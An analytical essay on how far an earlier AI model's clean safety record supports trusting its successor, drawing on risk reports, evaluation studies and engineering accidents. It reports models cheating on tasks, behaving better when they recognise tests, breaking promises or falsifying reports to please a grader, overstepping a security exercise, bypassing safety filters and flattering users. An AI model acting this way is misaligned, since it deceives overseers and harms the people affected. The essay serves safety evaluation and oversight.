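By February 2026 Anthropic was stating the limits of the argument more openly. It warned in the Opus 4.6 report that this was "not a fully general form of argument" and couldn't show in advance that all future models would be safe. The argument works only if people have already used a model that had similar training, was not dramatically less capable than the new one, and gave no significant warning signs although many people were looking for them. Anthropic thought Opus 4.5 met all three conditions, and again rated the risk very low but not negligible.

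In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote that Opus 4.6 plausibly differed too much from Opus 4.5 for the earlier model's good behaviour to provide strong assurance about the newer one. METR reached this view after seeing private information about the changes in scale and training and running its own tests. It classed this as a minor issue because it didn't think the overall conclusion depended on the comparison.

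Some evidence suggested that Opus 4.6 really did behave differently from Opus 4.5. In capability tests, METR found Opus 4.5 cheating in five runs and Opus 4.6 in 19, though it had used different setups and different procedures to detect cheating. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs, probably over twice as often as Opus 4.5. Anthropic, by contrast, had seen no significant increase in this kind of behaviour except when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. Anthropic had also found Opus 4.6 significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed, but later told METR that problems with the experiment had probably inflated the result.

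The evidence that Opus 4.6 was not dramatically more capable was also thin. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. METR pointed out that five had at first said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up.

METR agreed with the "very low" rating anyway, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. It was reasonable for METR to rely partly on Opus 4.6's own record, which is better evidence than its predecessor's, but a developer deciding whether to release a model has no record of public use to rely on.

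METR also found a gap in the new scope clause. The pilot report would have needed to be reviewed again if a rival AI developer began using Claude at scale, perhaps with weaker safeguards. Anthropic had dropped this condition, and METR wanted it restored. Partly for this reason, METR only "mostly" agreed that the risk would be low for later models within the scope, whereas in 2025 it had agreed without qualification.

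### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic also published a broader risk report in February 2026. In one section, it argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim.

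Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (2026) came out in mid-August and covered its models as of 15 July. In it, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The report still uses the continuity argument as one of four reasons to think that the models have no severe, widespread, undetected misalignment. Anthropic considered such misalignment "unlikely" given its experience with earlier models, "unlikely" given its tests of the new ones, and only "somewhat unlikely" given two arguments about training. It considered such misalignment "very unlikely" given all four reasons together.

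These grades partly address METR's 2025 complaint that it couldn't tell how much weight the continuity argument had. But adding up reasons in this way works only if they can fail separately. Suppose there is a 10% chance that experience with earlier models is misleading and a 10% chance that the tests are. If the two are independent, the chance that both are misleading is 1%, but if they always fail together, it is 10%. In the reports on Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, earlier Claude models helped to run or score the tests, so the two kinds of evidence were not fully independent.

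Anthropic lists among the limitations that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, which challenges the premise that small differences bring small changes in risk. It has also become harder to establish that the differences are small. According to ai.rud.is, models now score so close to the maximum on Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research that the tests can no longer measure how much better a new one is.

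When a predecessor's rating changes, every rating that depends on it needs review. Anthropic's "very low" rating for Opus 5 in July relied partly on the comparison with Fable 5. Three weeks later, Anthropic rated the risk as low for a group of models that included Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's weights. Opus 5 had not changed, but the comparison supporting its rating had become less reassuring. Risk reports also go out of date quickly. thezvi remarks in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's delay between the coverage date and publication would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. Anthropic released Opus 5 during that month.

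In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view of the new rating. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but more because the models had limited capabilities than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

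Their explanation weakens the continuity argument. A more capable successor with similar training may well be safe too if earlier models were safe because of how Anthropic trained them, but if they were just too weak to do much harm, their record is a poor guide to a stronger successor. A successor can also be more capable in ways that its developer has not fully measured. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much greater access to private data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low for the July models. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

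### Which conclusions a new model reopens

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described a general form of this difficulty. Every emerald examined so far is green. This fits the theory that all emeralds are green, but it fits equally well the theory that emeralds are green if first examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. The two theories predict different colors for emeralds first examined after that date. Similarly, a clean record among earlier models fits both "models trained this way are safe" and "models this weak are safe", but only the first implies that a stronger successor trained the same way will be safe.

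Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies Goodman's idea of projectibility to AI evaluation. A result is projectible if someone can justifiably extend it from the cases they observed to particular cases they did not. This depends on the specific inference, so a test result can be good evidence about more questions of the same type but poor evidence about professional work. Reynolds recommends describing both ends of the inference by the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome measured and the period. Any mismatch between the two ends needs its own evidence, even if it is between versions that share a name.

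Here is that comparison for the invoice company.

| Respect | Model A's record | Model B's job | Evidence that could connect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | A, with an employee approving each payment | B, acting alone | B's results on A's 30,000 invoices |
| Population | Invoices that A could match to an order | Those invoices, plus disputed ones and changes to bank details | Tests on disputed invoices and bank changes |
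| Conditions | A could only prepare payments | B can release money and edit records | Trials with B's full permissions and dummy accounts |
| Outcome | Serious failures after a human check | Serious failures without one | A count of the errors A made before employees corrected them |
| Period | The months when A was in use | The coming year, with new suppliers and new kinds of fraud | Tests on the most recent invoices, and a date for testing again |

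A comparison like this can catch the most common mistake, which is to draw a conclusion from two results that don't support it even when combined. Reynolds gives the example of a model that answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it has the relevant texts in front of it, and lawyers who catch 99% of the fabricated citations in a research tool's drafts. Both figures could be true even if a fifth of the finished memos omitted an important case, because neither study looked for omissions. Similarly, companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases, but researchers later found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries to two of them.

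Two results can also fail to combine even when one measures how often a model makes errors and the other how often people catch them. Suppose the company keeps its clerks, who caught four in five of A's errors, and tests show that B makes half as many errors as A. Half as many wrong payments will get through only if the clerks catch the same share of B's errors as of A's. If B's remaining errors look more plausible, the clerks will catch a smaller share, just as the doctor who knew the old system's weaknesses missed the new system's mistakes. In Reynolds's terms, the company needs the chance of a final error given both the draft error and the model that made it, but the old study gives only an average over A's errors.

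So when B replaces A, the company has to reassess more than the model's accuracy. The clerks' success rate was measured on A's payments and has to be measured again if they are to check B's. Even the estimate that a wrong payment costs $10,000 may no longer hold. When A matched an invoice to the wrong supplier, the company lost one payment, but if B saves the wrong bank details, every later payment to that supplier goes to the wrong account until somebody notices. The evidence that still applies is mostly about things other than the model, such as how many invoices arrive each month and which suppliers send them.

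Reynolds also warns against counting related models as separate confirmations. If six models share training data and their developer chose each one using the same tests, six clean records may be little more evidence than one. This is another reason to be cautious about the zero in six for B's family.

The company can avoid much of this by collecting evidence about B directly, which Reynolds calls replacement because it replaces the long inference from other models. METR did something similar when it gave weight to the weeks people had already spent using Opus 4.6. The company could have B process real invoices for a month while clerks still approve each payment, and audit every payment. It would then know how often B prepares a wrong payment under supervision, and would need inference only for how B behaves once the approvals stop.

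## How can a safe model be followed by an unsafe one?

Suppose the invoice company is right about Model A, which worked for months without doing serious harm. Model B could still be dangerous, even if the same developer trained it in much the same way. B may be able to do damage that A was too weak to do, or may recognise tests that A treated as real work. Longer training may have changed B's goals. The company may have given B more power, or B may share a fault with A that never showed in A's work.

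### Good behaviour or inability?

Like the evidence about Goodman's emeralds, A's clean record fits two explanations. A may have behaved well, or it may have been unable to do harm. The more likely the second explanation is, the less A's record should reassure the company about a more capable B.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the developer's training method produces models that would divert payments to a fraudster if they could. If A had the ability, a badly disposed A would almost certainly have tried it at some point in 30,000 audited tasks, so the clean record nearly rules this out. If A lacked the ability, its record would have been clean either way, and the 10% stays where it was. Let *d* be the initial doubt and *u* the probability that A was unable to divert payments. The doubt that remains after a long clean record is

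(*d* × *u*) ÷ (*d* × *u* + 1 − *d*).

If the company thinks there was a 50% chance that A had the ability to do harm, its doubt falls only from 10% to 5.3%, and more clean tasks won't reduce it further. If it is 90% sure that A had the ability, its doubt falls to 1.1%. So to rely on A's good tendencies, the company needs evidence that A could have done harm and didn't. Even then, it has to assume that A wasn't waiting for a better opportunity.

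METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* separates these explanations by assessing means (what harmful actions AI agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite safeguards). METR studied agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring. This reassurance depended on the agents' limited means, and METR expected it to weaken substantially within months. Jurkovic and colleagues likewise attributed the low risk of Anthropic's July models more to limited capabilities than to alignment training.

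As models improve, it also becomes harder to show that they can't do something. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it prioritised poorly in an open-ended research task.

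A model can be much more capable than its predecessor even if the version number has barely changed. In November, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 to be "a substantial step above" Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on one benchmark and information from Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that the new model had not reached the company's second threshold for biological weapons, but doubted that Anthropic's methods would identify in advance a model that had. Still, greater ability doesn't in itself make a model more likely to do harm, and a stronger model may make fewer careless mistakes.

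### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. If a successor has more of it, the same test score can mean something different.

Suppose models A and B both misbehave in 4% of tests, and neither ever misbehaves in a test it recognises. A recognises 20% of the tests and B recognises 80%. All of A's misbehaviour then occurs in the 80% of tests it mistakes for real work, so it misbehaves in 5% of those. B mistakes only 20% of the tests for real work, so it misbehaves in 20% of those. Even if B misbehaved in only 2% of all tests, half A's rate, it would misbehave in 10% of the tests it mistook for real work, twice A's rate.

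A test can also make a model look less safe than it is. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it detects that its actions there have no consequences.

To measure the ability itself, they showed 12 models 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. In all three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. Google's scores rose from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI's rose from 0.78 to 0.83 over three models. Anthropic's rose from 0.76 for Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Opus 4.6, but Haiku is Anthropic's small model, so that increase may partly reflect size rather than generation.

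These scores show what models can do when asked directly, but a model may not consider the question unprompted. The measurement is also easily skewed. In a side experiment, 11.25% of the variation in models' ratings of real conversations depended on which model had written the replies, enough to change how models ranked. Li and colleagues developed a correction for this, but the scores above don't include it.

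Anthropic looks for signs of test awareness inside its models during automated audits. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a judge found evidence in 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The figure was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how these choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how far to discount the audit.

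A small experiment suggests one way to investigate this question. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

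Fable 5.2 looks more than seven times as honest as its predecessor with the line, but only 1.7 times as honest without it. So some of the reduction in cheating remains when the test is less obvious, but a developer who used only obvious tests would greatly overestimate it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the table covers only one task.

Test awareness can also leave people unable to compare models. One set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 used extreme scenarios, such as an opportunity for blackmail, and the model often remarked that they looked like tests. Anthropic therefore did not trust the results to represent real behaviour and did not publish them in full (quoted in Willison, 2025).

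Counting how often models mention being tested is a poor measure of their awareness of tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports no sign of this awareness in at least 93.9% of the answers that six open models gave on an honesty benchmark. But Anthropic found that Mythos 5 does not always say so when it is aware of being tested, so a model that never mentions tests may still recognise them.

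### Training that changes what a model aims at

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some models may learn to do what their developers want, and others may learn to do whatever the grader rewards. The two kinds behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

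*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate them. The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

1. They took an early and a late version and made two copies of each.
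2. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, stating that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained the other copy on documents that stated the reverse.
3. They gave each copy a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish only by breaking the promise.
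4. They compared how often the two copies broke it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended much more than the earlier version's on how the documents described the grader. In the condition where the grader rewarded honesty, promise-breaking fell from 24% in the earlier version to 9% in the late one. Someone who tested only that condition might have concluded that further training had made the model more honest.

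A second task, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator, gave a similar result. The researchers also tested four versions on harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, later versions increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the results changed much less across versions. This suggests that later versions had become more responsive to the grader's preferences in particular, rather than to documents in general.

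The study covers one training run of one model, and the versions were not the o3 that OpenAI released. Most of the tasks were short programming exercises, and the evidence for a rise was mixed in two of the four main task sets. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in other ways. The researchers checked several alternative explanations, including that later versions absorb documents better, but none adequately explained the trend.

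The effect may be much larger in some models than in others. The researchers tested two models that others had trained in a way that taught them to cheat on programming tests. On one measure, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

A developer could therefore use the same method and the same grader for A and B, train B for longer, and get a model with different aims. If B was trained for longer, the shared method is a weaker reason to trust B than it seems.

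### The same behaviour with more access

B may behave just as A would have and still cause more harm, because it can reach more systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, as was its standard practice at the time, and the safeguards Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

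These figures can't show whether internet access made the model more likely to overstep, because there is no matching set of runs without it. But a model confined to the simulated network could not have affected outsiders, so a clean record there would be weak evidence of how the model would behave with internet access.

A new model's filters may also permit more. Anthropic's filters for Fable 5 restricted searches for security flaws in software, whereas those for Fable 5.1 let any user search source code for them. This helps people who want to fix the flaws, and Anthropic still blocks riskier requests. But Fable 5's months in general use provide little evidence about such searches, because its filters restricted them.

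More users can have a similar effect. Anthropic detected Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks, or launching other agents with such checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. If the true rate were 0.01%, a million responses would contain 100 such cases, and 100 million would contain 10,000. Even if the model were no worse, one of those cases would have many more chances to do serious damage.

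Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a lower price, faster output and recently expanded programmes that let organisations apply to use the less restricted Mythos. All three could increase use, though wider use also reveals faults sooner.

### An update that passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April and published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

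In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it relied too much on short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives more detail. The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

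If that explanation is right, the old version's acceptable behaviour depended on a balance between rewards, and its good record didn't show how easily that balance could shift. But it remains provisional, because OpenAI doesn't report an experiment that isolates the effect of each change.

Most of the usual checks gave good results. The model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, including those of behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching related problems.

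Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. Their job was to catch what the automated tests missed, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone. It released the update because trial users had responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

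Staff monitored the release for two days and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and the next day began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. They could act quickly partly because the fault was easy to see in ordinary conversations.

OpenAI then committed to several changes in procedure:

- It would let problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality block a release, even if the evidence came from testers' judgement and the user trial looked good.
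- It would add tests for sycophancy to the release process.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model first.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The last change addressed a clear case of inherited trust. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the difference to be fairly subtle, but it later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

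### Faults that pass from one model to the next

In all of these cases, the successor or its situation differs from what came before, but a successor can also be unsafe because it inherited a fault that nobody noticed in its predecessor. The simplest way this can happen is that the successor starts from its predecessor's weights, and further training may leave the hidden fault in place. A stranger way is subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits.

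*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers. They then train a "student" model on the rest, without showing it the instruction about cats. In some cases, when asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats far more often than it did before the training.

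Cloud and colleagues, who reported the effect in 2025, found that it generally fails when the teacher and student start from different models. A short calculation shows why a shared start matters. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and a small change *t* to the teacher's weights gives it the trait. This changes the teacher's outputs, including its lists of numbers, by about *Jt*, where the matrix *J* describes how outputs respond to small changes in the weights. A student that takes a small training step to imitate those outputs changes its own weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*Jt*. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, we multiply the two changes together:

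*t* · *J*ᵀ*Jt* = |*Jt*|² ≥ 0.

The result is never negative, so the student can't move away from the teacher, whatever the data are about. If the student had started from a different model, it would have a different *J*, so the guarantee would no longer hold, and the same change in weights might have nothing to do with cats.

The calculation doesn't show that the trait will become strong enough to notice, and Nief and colleagues found that it often doesn't. The effect appeared when they trained a small set of added weights (a common method called LoRA, which takes relatively little compute), but it was weak or absent if that set was too small or too large. It disappeared when they trained all the student's weights. It also varied between animals and models, and they didn't find it in Llama 3.1.

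The trait also depended on the model's instructions. In one setting, a student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% when given none. The untrained model mentioned them in 8.9%. Someone who tested the student without those instructions could easily have missed the trait. A fault that depends on context could stay hidden in Model A and appear in Model B because the company had rewritten the instructions.

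Developers train models on other models' outputs. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT's models partly on ideal responses written by people or by existing models, and Anthropic's training data for Fable 5.1 included synthetic data from other models. Neither company says how often the model that produces the data and the model trained on it share a starting point. The experiments mostly concern harmless preferences, so they are better evidence that filtering for suspicious content can fail than that dangerous traits commonly spread this way.

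### Have newer models improved?

Newer models often do better on their developers' behavioural tests. The table draws on Anthropic's 2026 system cards for Mythos 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and on *Automated Behavioral Audit*, which summarises results for the earlier Mythos Preview.

| Model | Compared with | What improved | What got worse or raised doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Nearly all safety and alignment measures | About 30% more test awareness |
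| Mythos 5 | Earlier Claude models | Ahead of most of them on alignment | Slightly behind Mythos Preview |
| Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Most alignment measures, including false claims and flattery | Remarked on tests significantly more often |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Alignment on the automated audit, where it scored best of any Claude model so far | Slightly more false factual claims |
| Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | Overall behaviour on the audit | Less honest under pressure |
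| Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 | Long conversations about biological weapons | Refused malicious requests to agents less often than any other model tested |

This is evidence against assuming that newer models are generally less safe. But the improvement isn't steady, since Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall than Opus 5. An overall score can also hide a decline in the behaviour that matters most to a particular user. Even a real improvement can hurt people who have learned to work around the old model's mistakes.

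A rising score may also reflect a weakness in the test. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* describes an example from 2023, though in that case the score fell. Researchers gave GPT-4 500 prime numbers and asked whether each was prime. The model was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, suspected that it had never checked the numbers and that its usual answer had just changed from yes to no. On such a test, a model that always answered yes would score 100%, and one that always answered no would score zero. If half of the numbers had not been prime, both would have scored 50%. A safety test that contains only harmful requests has the same weakness, because a model that refuses everything will pass it. This is why Anthropic also counts refusals of harmless requests.

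A developer could check whether B is really better than A by running both on new tests and varying how obvious it is that they are tests. If B's advantage shrinks as the tests become more realistic, which happened with Fable 5.2, part of that advantage probably comes from B recognising tests.

The developer could also create a deliberately faulty version of B and check that the tests still catch the fault. Højmark and colleagues did something similar before studying o3, training three models to please a known party and checking whether their method identified it. It mostly did, but for a model trained to please users, the results on three of the four sets of tasks pointed slightly towards the grader instead. They attributed this to weak training of that model, not to a flaw in the method.

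Opus 5 scored better than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's audit, but in ordinary work it was not less likely to try to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately. When Anthropic monitored both models in internal use, such attempts occurred at comparable rates, below 0.01% of responses. Both results may be right, because the audit covers many more kinds of behaviour.

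## What have other industries learned from approving products by their predecessors?

Engineers and regulators judged new products by their predecessors long before anyone did so with AI models, and most of those products turned out fine. A few failed so badly that investigators identified the assumptions people had made about the predecessors. A company replacing Model A with Model B could easily make the same assumptions.

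### The Therac-25 and the safeguards that hid a fault

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the events from lawsuits and government records in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had earlier built the Therac-6 and Therac-20 with a French company. Both machines added a computer to older equipment that could work without one, and kept that equipment's interlocks, the physical devices that stop the beam when something is set wrongly. AECL reused software from both machines in the Therac-25 but left out some of the interlocks and relied on the software in their place.

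The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong, and a turntable moved the right equipment for each treatment into the beam's path. If an operator chose X-rays by mistake and quickly changed the entry to electrons, one part of the software moved the turntable to the electron position while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. Two patients in Tyler, Texas, died after overdoses of this kind in 1986. Their hospital had treated more than 500 people with the machine in the two years before the first of these accidents.

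The Therac-20 contained the same error. At the University of Chicago, new students kept tripping its fuses and breakers, sometimes three times a week, and then the problem would disappear for months. After the Tyler accidents, the physicist Frank Borger found that the students' unusual ways of editing the settings were triggering the error. Leveson and Turner explain that it was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because separate protective circuits stopped the beam from turning on.

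The older machine's clean record was therefore evidence about the software and the interlocks together, but little evidence about the software alone. In its March 1983 safety analysis, AECL assumed that testing, including use in the field, had already reduced programming errors, and it left out any that remained. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying the number. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the Therac-25 that same month as "substantially equivalent" to a machine already on the market, according to the agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database.

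In *Medical Devices*, Leveson says that AECL confused reliability with safety. The software was reliable, since it had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. But "safety is a quality of the system in which the software is used", and AECL had changed that system.

An update then made matters worse. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL modified the switches that sense the turntable's position and told hospitals that its analysis showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude" (a factor of 100,000). That December, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn after treatment on a modified machine. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had not believed it was an overdose because AECL had added safety devices and claimed such a large improvement. AECL also told the hospital that there had apparently been no similar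 injuries. The staff could not check the claim, and they did not recognise the overdose until a second patient was injured about a year later.

An AI model is in a similar position whenever something outside it has been catching its mistakes. Model A, with clerks approving every payment, resembles the Therac-20, and Model B, which pays suppliers by itself, resembles the Therac-25. Before removing a safeguard, a company should count how often the safeguard stopped a mistake, as Borger's fuses did, as well as how often harm got past it.

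The comparison between the Therac-25 and language models is weaker when it comes to repairs. Once the hospital physicist in Tyler learned to type fast enough, he could reproduce the Therac-25 error at will, and the manufacturer, AECL, could find the code responsible. A language model may misbehave in one run and not the next, and usually no single line of code is responsible.

Safeguards can also fail together with the system they guard. Leveson observes in *The Therac-25*, 30 years after the accidents, that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use. The filters and monitors around an AI model are often AI models too, so a developer can't assume they will fail independently of the model they guard.

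### Ariane 5 and the limits nobody wrote down

The navigation software that destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket had worked well on Ariane 4. The official inquiry report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the accident to one number that became too large.

The software calculated a quantity called horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal speed. It stored the result as a 64-bit floating-point number, which can hold very large values, and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. A hypothetical bias of 8,000 on Ariane 4 would fit in that range, but a bias five times as large on Ariane 5, 40,000, would not. The failure on 4 June 1996 took a few seconds.

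1. About 37 seconds into the launch sequence, the number overflowed in the backup navigation unit, which shut down as its specification required.
2. Less than a tenth of a second later, the main unit shut down too, because it was running identical software on the same flight.
3. The rocket's central computer read the main unit's diagnostic message as flight data, and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.
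4. The rocket veered sharply, broke up and destroyed itself.

Engineers had identified seven variables at risk of this kind of overflow and protected four. They left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected to limit the computer's workload, and because they believed that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of horizontal bias on Ariane 4's flight path. But the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it.

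The rocket did not need the calculation after lift-off. On Ariane 4, the software kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight so that the launch team could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, a feature they had used once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and no use for the feature. Lions presumes that engineers kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well. That is usually sensible, but here it kept a function that served no purpose and created a risk.

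They also missed a good opportunity to find the fault. The project originally planned to include the real navigation units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 it decided to use software imitations instead, partly because it considered the units already fully qualified. When investigators later ran the real software with the actual flight path, they reproduced the failure. In response, ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) promised simulations of real trajectories and a re-examination of all the software embedded in the rocket's equipment. The inquiry also asked that reviewers be told explicitly about every restriction on the use of such equipment.

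The same lesson applies to any AI model that works in harder conditions than its predecessor did. A model that behaved well on ten-minute tasks may behave differently on three-day tasks, when its notes have grown long and its early mistakes have compounded. Having two copies of Model B check each payment would not help the company much either, because both could accept the same forged invoice, just as both navigation units failed on the same number.

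Ariane's engineers could have written down the condition their software relied on, because it was a limit on a single number. Nobody can list the conditions that a large language model relies on, so its developer has to find the limits by testing, which is at least much easier than testing a rocket.

### The 737 MAX and the part that had not changed

Aviation regulators let a manufacturer certify a new aircraft as a change to an older type. *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) describes the MAX as the 12th derivative of the 737, which US regulators first certified in 1967. Under the US Changed Product Rule, the manufacturer has to show that the changed parts and the areas they affect comply with the applicable standards, but it doesn't have to reassess the rest. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in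 March 2019, killing 346 people.

In both accidents, a software function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor was giving false readings. Boeing had first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds, where it needed larger movements of the tail surface that tilts the aircraft up or down. *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (Anchorage Daily News, 2019) summarises the findings of Indonesian investigators, who found that Boeing raised the limit on each movement from the 0.6 degrees in the original safety assessment to 2.5 degrees. Boeing did not update the assessment in time.

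Several people had reasons to think that MCAS was minor. Boeing presented it as a modification of the earlier model's speed trim system, so it was "not an area of emphasis" for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*. Boeing also rated the effect of an unintended MCAS movement in normal flight as "Major", which did not require a more rigorous analysis, according to the Indonesian report quoted by AirInsight. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that the FAA's flight-test staff knew MCAS had become more powerful, but the FAA representative who approved the changes told investigators that nobody had passed this on.

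A judgement about an early version of MCAS remained in use after that version had been replaced. An AI developer makes the same mistake if it tests a model halfway through development, keeps training it or gives it more tools, and then releases it based on the earlier results.

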